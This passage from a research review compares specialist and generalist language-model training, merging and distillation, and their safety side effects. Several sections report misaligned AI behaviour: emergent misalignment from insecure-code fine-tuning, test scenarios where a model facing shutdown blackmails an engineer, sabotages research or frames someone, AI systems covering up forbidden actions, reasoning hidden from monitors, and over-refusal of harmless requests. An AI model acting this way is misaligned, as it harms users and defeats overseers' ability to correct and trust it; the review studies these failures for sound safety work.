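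In all eight comparisons, the composite score improved but unsafe answers became more common, so a developer who chose between versions by that score would pick the less safe one. Unsafe answers rose by seven or eight points in TrinityX and four or five in AlignX.

Under this formula, a model that returned an empty answer to every prompt would score 0, because it would win no comparisons, give no information and cause no harm. That is better than H³Fusion's starting model, which scores −3.1. The formula also gives similar scores to two H³Fusion models that few developers would regard as nearly equivalent. The honesty model, which wins 7% of comparisons, scores 14.9, and the helpfulness model, which answers unsafely 46% of the time, scores 15.8.

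Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent or hard to compare. H³Fusion and TrinityX start from the same model but report win rates of 13.8% and 36.8% for it, so the test conditions must have differed. Comparing changes within each system is therefore safer than comparing the systems. AlignX's headline gain of 171.5% in win rate is the relative difference between its figure for the base model (37.45) and H³Fusion's figure for the same model (13.79), so it is weak evidence about the effect of combining three properties. For the combined DeepSeek model, AlignX gives a win rate of 97.10 in a table and 92.10 in the text. On all three measures, the figures in the text are identical to that model's results on a different benchmark, which looks like a copying error.

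### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

While TrinityX and AlignX trained for properties that everyone wants, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model in a narrow, undesirable habit can make it misbehave in ways that go far beyond the training data. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned well-behaved models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, and they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

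Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code was not enough to produce the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code did not change in this way either when the code was framed as educational, which gave the assistant a legitimate reason to write it. This leaves writing vulnerable code without a good reason as the remaining explanation. Plausibly, the model learned something general about the kind of assistant that would do this, and applied it elsewhere.

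*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow fine-tuning in its subtitle as "eroding" safety alignment. On that view, the new training wears away earlier safety training rather than teaching the model a new character. The two accounts suggest different precautions. If safety training wears away, mixing some of it into the new data should help in every case, and even harmless data should eventually cause damage. If the model infers a character from its examples, their framing should matter more than their number. The educational control favours the character account, since it changed the framing but kept the vulnerabilities. It does not rule out erosion, because the framing may also have reduced how far the model had to move from its earlier behaviour.

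This is a concern for developers of specialist models because testing the trained task would not reveal the problem. A coding benchmark measures whether programs run, and insecure programs often run well. Even a security check would detect only the security flaws in the code.

### Refusals and lost abilities

Safety training can also do harm by working too broadly. Huang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that safety-trained models often choose a safe response over a helpful one. The refusals to discuss yogurt in Lee and colleagues' experiments are an extreme case.

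A small rise in mistaken refusals can matter more than a large gain in correct ones, because most requests are harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one request in 100 is dangerous, and that safety training raises refusals of dangerous requests from 70% to 95% and refusals of harmless ones from 2% to 12%. In 10,000 requests, the model correctly refuses 25 more and wrongly refuses 990 more. Testing only on dangerous requests would show the 25-point gain but not the added wrong refusals, so the tests should also include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

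Whether such a change counts as a loss depends on the use. Huang and colleagues argue that priorities should be ordered differently in different contexts. They put harmlessness first in education, where the users may be children, and helpfulness first in creative work. An expert asking about software vulnerabilities needs technical detail that might be unsuitable for a general audience. A developer could reasonably accept more refusals in a tutoring product, though it is still worth measuring how much they hinder users.

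Safety training may also lower reasoning scores, but fine-tuning on physics can lower them too. A drop after safety training would not by itself show that safety and reasoning conflict, so experiments need a control fine-tuned on neutral data.

There is evidence that developers can avoid most of such a loss. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce one failure at a time, such as deception, flattery of the user, or compliance with attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Each agent, built with Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one GPU, and used the benchmark results to improve the method. Across ten failures, the best methods significantly reduced the one they targeted and largely preserved general ability.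 However, the agents were searching for methods that preserve ability, so the result does not estimate how much ability models lose in ordinary safety training.

### Advice that changed behaviour in another setting

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking positive transfer. It studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the agent learns that it will soon be shut down and finds emails about an engineer's affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another it could sabotage research, and in the third it could frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

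The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on similar dilemmas, using about 10,000 generated examples in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. For a better version, they instructed the assistant to discuss its values as it wrote the examples, then removed those instructions before training. Their most efficient dataset instead contained ordinary conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no decision of its own to make in these conversations and no tools to act with.

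| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

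The advice data matched the best result with 1/28 of the text. The last row is the closest to a neutral control. For the full dataset, Claude compared each draft answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Training on conversations that had the same subject and format but skipped this step hardly reduced misbehaviour. So the benefit came from the quality of the advice, and practice at discussing ethics was not enough.

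The more important difference appeared on separate audits, which test for many kinds of misbehaviour in situations unlike the dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on these audits, while the advice model had the best overall score of the experimental models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in a test can leave a wider problem in place and make the test useless for detecting it. They see signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

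The dilemmas were not fully held out for the advice model either, because the researchers used scores on them to compare the many datasets they tried. The best score is therefore probably slightly inflated, and the audits are the fairer measure. A model can also achieve a low misbehaviour rate by doing nothing, which is a reason to report helpfulness on ordinary agent tasks alongside it.

Other results in the study suggest why safety training had failed to carry over to these dilemmas. Most of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chat without tools, whereas the dilemmas involve an agent that can send emails. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to the chat prompts made behaviour on the dilemmas improve slightly faster during training, although no task needed the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other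 than Claude, as if part of its training applied only to a character named Claude.

The researchers trained the model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, to change its expectations of AI characters in general. None of the stories was about blackmail. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which is substantial transfer from text so unlike the test. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at harmlessness. It is less clear whether it would survive long training on coding or mathematics.

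### How far good behaviour spreads

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher gave a more pessimistic general assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience, and the post gives no rates, but it carries some weight because Lindsey's team investigates such failures. The post mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

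Lindsey's view is compatible with the success of the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues tried many less effective datasets before finding that one, and the kinds of data a developer would try first worked least well. Good generalisation is therefore possible, but a developer should not expect it by default.

The automated agents of Chen and colleagues trained models against particular benchmarks, but their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This may be because each agent had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one. Anthropic adds that the audits only approximate real misbehaviour, and that the study did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who makes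 a model safe and then trains it to specialise in coding would need that test.

The gap between a specialist and a generalist is measured only on the specialist's own target, so it leaves out these side effects. A coding specialist could lead the generalist by five points on code and still give harmful advice in conversation. Before choosing the specialist, the developer should run the same safety tests on the starting model, the specialist and the generalist. The tests should cover dangerous requests, harmless requests that look similar, questions that often draw false answers, and tasks in which the model can act through tools. If the specialist does worse, training a second specialist on an equal amount of ordinary code will help show whether the data or fine-tuning itself caused the problem.

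Reading the model's written reasoning during these tests is useful but increasingly insufficient. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a specialist built on a similar model could misbehave for reasons that never appear in its text. Lindsey's team is working on methods to inspect a model's internal activity directly. A developer with access to the parameters could use such methods to compare a specialist with its starting model.

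## Evidence from developers' reports and industrial studies

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two Chinese models from 2025, each finished training with reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains. In 2026, several developers of large general models instead trained specialists and then distilled them into one model. Their reports explain how and sometimes why they did this, but often leave out the specialists' scores, which are needed to measure the gap between the specialists and the final model.

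### Specialists first, then one model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the usual pattern. Its developer trained separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist had supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO with rewards suited to its domain. A single model then learned from all these specialists by on-policy distillation. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes combining four specialists in a similar way to make a model for engineering work.

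Some of these pipelines still include joint training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes how Upstage, a Korean company, first trained its 250-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on many science and mathematics tasks together. After this joint training had given the model broad skills, Upstage trained twelve specialists: three for reasoning, five for agents and tools, and four for preferences and safety, including one for declining to answer when unsure.

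*Motif 3* gives the most specific reasons for training specialists. Motif Technologies, another Korean company, decided against training one policy on all 13 of its domains because their checkers differed greatly in speed and in how much their rewards varied. An attempt at a terminal task could take up to an hour, while software can check many mathematics answers almost immediately. The company also wanted to keep a failure in one domain from affecting the others. It grouped the domains into six reinforcement learning runs and trained a seventh specialist, for software engineering, by supervised fine-tuning.

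Separate runs also let a developer adjust each reward without affecting the other domains. For Korean chat, an acceptable answer received the highest reward if it was between 512 and 1,023 tokens long, a rule that would make little sense for mathematics.

Teams can develop specialists in parallel, repeat a failed run without disturbing the others, and add a new specialist later. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists this flexibility as an advantage of distillation. These are mostly engineering reasons for using specialists, and they don't imply that a jointly trained model would score lower.

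Some of the specialists also cover more than one domain. One of Motif's covers code and science, and another covers dialogue, instruction following and safety. The company evidently accepted training related domains together and mainly wanted to avoid mixing tasks that needed very different training.

### The few published specialist scores

The MiMo-V2-Flash report is unusual in listing its specialists' scores beside those of the final model. Its table includes the main tests on which a separate specialist was the best teacher.

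| Test | Before distillation | Best specialist | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The recovery rate is 89% on these six tests and 110% without BrowseComp, so nearly all of the loss is in web search, where the final model kept less than a third of the specialist's gain. This contradicts the report's claim that distillation preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. The default training method also adds rewards for successful answers, so some of the final model's leads over the specialists may come from further reinforcement learning rather than from combining them.

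On other tests, the student itself was the best available teacher. During distillation, its score on difficult chat prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1, but its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, a loss that a developer would have missed by checking only the specialists' domains.

The Solar and Motif reports compare their final models with other companies' models instead of with their own specialists. Motif plots the rewards that six of its specialists earned during training, but gives no benchmark scores for them. Solar Open 2 scored 70.4 on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 15.4 for its predecessor. The new model also has more than twice as many parameters, a different architecture and new training data, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of consolidation.

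The missing specialist scores would show whether Upstage's student model at least matched the specialists. This matters because Upstage deliberately left out rewards for successful answers when training the student. It argued that the specialists had already learned from those rewards, and it accepted that training would not directly reward the student for surpassing them.

The popularity of distilling specialists into one model is weak evidence that this method gives better models than joint training. A company that tries several mixtures may report only the one it used, and later developers can copy a published recipe without testing the alternatives. The MiMo report compares distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only on one mathematics test and one coding test. A full comparison would cover every domain and include the compute used to train the specialists.

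### Six specialists far from their starting model

Liang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, published a much more detailed industrial study in November 2026. It covers the six widely separated specialist models described in the section on combining models, all of which started from an internal model based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The researchers compared several ways to combine the specialists. IM-MOPD, the best earlier method in their tests, starts distillation from a merged model and adjusts the teachers' contributions during training.

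| Capability | Start | Specialist | Plain average | TIES | Plain distillation | IM-MOPD | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 71.70 | 75.73 | 73.04 | 72.54 | 73.37 | 75.09 | 75.60 |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 60.11 | 60.22 | 60.68 | 61.41 | 62.90 |
| Multi-step business tasks | 72.90 | 74.56 | 71.94 | 72.20 | 69.26 | 73.49 | 74.30 |
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 80.21 | 83.06 | 81.51 | 81.49 | 80.90 |
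| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 74.40 | 75.15 | 75.87 | 77.57 | 78.90 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 66.07 | 66.50 | 66.34 | 68.66 | 68.80 |
| Average | 70.10 | 73.67 | 70.96 | 71.61 | 71.17 | 72.95 | 73.57 |
| Recovery rate | 0% | 100% | 24.1% | 42.3% | 30.0% | 79.8% | 97.0% |

The full recipe scored at most 0.8 points below any specialist and beat the perception specialist by 1.3 points. This lead noticeably raises the average, and the recovery rate would be about 91% if the perception score were capped at the specialist's level.

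The recovery rates also make the differences look large, because the specialists had gained only 3.6 points on average. The full recipe leads IM-MOPD by 17 percentage points in recovery rate but by only 0.6 points in average score. Its lead over plain averaging is larger, at 2.6 points.

Outsiders can't fully check these results, since Liang and colleagues measured four of the six capabilities only with undisclosed internal tests. Their study shows that a careful recipe can combine these specialists. However, they didn't train one model jointly on all six capabilities, so the study can't show that training specialists was better than joint training.

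### How the full recipe works

The researchers measured how similarly the student and a specialist continue the same text. At each position in the student's answer, they listed each model's 32 most probable next tokens and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. If 24 tokens appear on both, the overlap is 75%. Before any merging, the average overlap ranged from 69% for general reasoning to 86% for perception.

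Low overlap makes distillation harder, because reverse KL only weakly trains the student to produce tokens that are likely under the specialist but that the student rarely generates.

The researchers tested the effect of changing each part of the recipe. These recovery rates are for the main distillation stage, before a short final refinement.

| Change to the recipe | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
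| Start from the original model instead of a merge | 71.4% |
| Choose prompts at random | 77.4% |
| Do not repeat failed prompts | 85.3% |
| Give every token equal weight | 60.7% |
| Remove the self teacher | 60.8% |

The student starts as an equal average of the original model and the six specialists. This merged model is too weak to be the final product, but it raised the overlap with every specialist by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

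**Query selection.** For tasks with checkable answers, the researchers kept prompts that the specialist answered correctly and the original model did not. After the first quarter of training, they also repeated prompts that the student had failed. Random prompts produced lower distillation loss and higher overlap but worse scores, probably because the models already agreed on most of them. Task scores are therefore a better basis than distillation loss for choosing between versions.

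The recipe balances supervision across specialists by averaging the loss over each answer, then over each specialist's prompts, and then giving all specialists equal weight. The student's answers averaged about 5,500 tokens in general reasoning and 1,100 in perception, so if every token counted equally, one reasoning answer would have five times the influence of one perception answer. When the researchers did weight every token equally, multi-step business tasks got the largest share of the training signal, but the student scored 71.3 on them, below the original model's 72.9.

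The self teacher is a frozen copy of the merged model that teaches the student on prompts the original model could already answer. It acts much like a drift penalty. Without it, the general reasoning score fell to 73.1, about two points below the original model's. According to Liang and colleagues, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra similarly uses an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covers.

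Replacing reverse KL divergence with forward KL reduced the recovery rate to 44.6% and lowered the average score by about 1.7 points. Micius-Flash nevertheless uses forward KL, and in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* the same change lowered the average by only 0.4 points. One developer's best setting may therefore not suit another.

After the main stage, general reasoning was the only capability that had recovered less than half of its specialist's gain on the validation prompts. The researchers averaged the student with the general reasoning specialist, which reduced its overlap with the domain reasoning specialist. They then used both specialists as teachers for ten more updates, while a frozen copy of the student preserved the other four capabilities. General reasoning rose from 76.8 to 78.9, but business understanding and domain reasoning each lost nearly a point. The refinement took 35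 GPU hours and the main stage took 550, not counting the specialists' training.

Every trained method had the same number of updates, but the comparison with earlier methods slightly favours the new recipe because it repeats failed prompts, which could nearly double the number of prompts in its later updates. Even without this repetition, the main stage recovered 85.3%, more than IM-MOPD, so the extra training doesn't explain the whole lead.

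### The recipe on a small open model

Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with public models, data and tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on a public reasoning dataset, then made three specialists from the resulting model by supervised fine-tuning and two by reinforcement learning.

| Domain and test | Specialist's training | Initial overlap | Start | Specialist | Plain distillation | Recipe, main stage |
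|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | Supervised | 66% | 69.5 | 80.7 | 67.2 | 74.7 |
| Law (CaseHOLD) | Supervised | 69% | 61.8 | 73.4 | 63.9 | 71.0 |
| Tool use (τ²-Bench Telecom) | Supervised | 69% | 5.3 | 66.7 | 52.6 | 69.3 |
| Finance (FinQA) | Reinforcement | 84% | 59.1 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 75.0 |
| Instructions (IFBench) | Reinforcement | 77% | 24.9 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 59.4 |

Plain averaging recovered 26.1% of the specialists' gain, plain distillation recovered 71.0%, and IM-MOPD recovered 94.1%. The new recipe recovered 95.7% in its main stage and 97.5% after refinement. Refinement raised the medical score to 77.3 and the legal score to 71.6.

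Despite the high average, the final model scored 3.4 points below the medical specialist and recovered only 70% of that specialist's gain. A developer building a medical assistant would have good reason to keep the specialist. Tool use has a large influence on the average because its specialist improved by 61 points, nearly half of the five specialists' combined gain.

### Distance from the starting model

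Plain distillation worked well for the two specialists trained with reinforcement learning, keeping 93% of the gain in finance and 98% in instruction following. For the specialists trained with supervised fine-tuning, it kept 77% of the gain in tool use and 18% in law, and it left the medical score below its starting point. The MiMo results are similar. BrowseComp was the only test in that table whose best specialist came from supervised fine-tuning, and that specialist was by far the hardest to match.

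These are only a few cases, and they differ in domain as well as training method. Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already writes, so it tends to keep a specialist close to its starting model. Supervised fine-tuning can teach wording and formats that the starting model would almost never have produced.

Specialists that stay close to one another are easier to combine, whether by merging or distillation. Merging loses less performance when the models are closer, as the theory predicts. In distillation, the likely tokens are mostly the same for the student and the teacher, so small changes to those tokens' probabilities can correct the student.

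This helps explain why smaller controlled studies found that a single model nearly matched the specialists. Wu and colleagues trained their specialists only by reinforcement learning, and merging them lowered scores by at most 0.2 points on average. In Liang and colleagues' industrial experiment, the merged models scored 2.1 to 2.7 points lower than the specialists, so the difference appears in points as well as in recovery rates.

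Initial overlap averaged about 73% in the open experiment and 78% in the industrial one, yet plain distillation recovered 71% in the first and only 30% in the second, so overlap doesn't fully explain the results. The domains, the data and the size of the possible gains probably matter too.

*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, from the online retailer JD.com and several universities, is another partial exception. Its five specialists for images and text all finished with reinforcement learning, and most of them had supervised fine-tuning first. An equal merge still recovered 74% of their average gain, and 50 updates of distillation raised this to 92%. (The 67% given earlier for the merge is the average of the five domains' separate recovery rates.)

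The specialists' shared skills may explain why merging worked so well there. The starting model scored 51.3 on finding items on a screen, and four of the five specialists scored about 60 or more, so several of them contributed to the same improvement. Two specialists had trained on data from all the domains before specialising. One of them, the document specialist, averaged 68.4 across the five domains, above the merged model's 67.6 and only 1.4 points below the final model.

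In the same study, a single model fine-tuned on pooled data trailed the specialists by 2.4 to 8.2 points in their own domains. The specialists had reinforcement learning and the pooled model did not, so the gap may not be due to joint training. The comparison would have been much more useful if the pooled model had also received reinforcement learning on all five domains.

Researchers could test the effect of distance more directly by saving the same specialists at several points in training and combining the specialists from each point. The domains and data would stay the same while the specialists moved further from their starting model. If the recovery rate fell steadily as they did, this would be much more convincing evidence for distance as the explanation than comparisons between separate studies.
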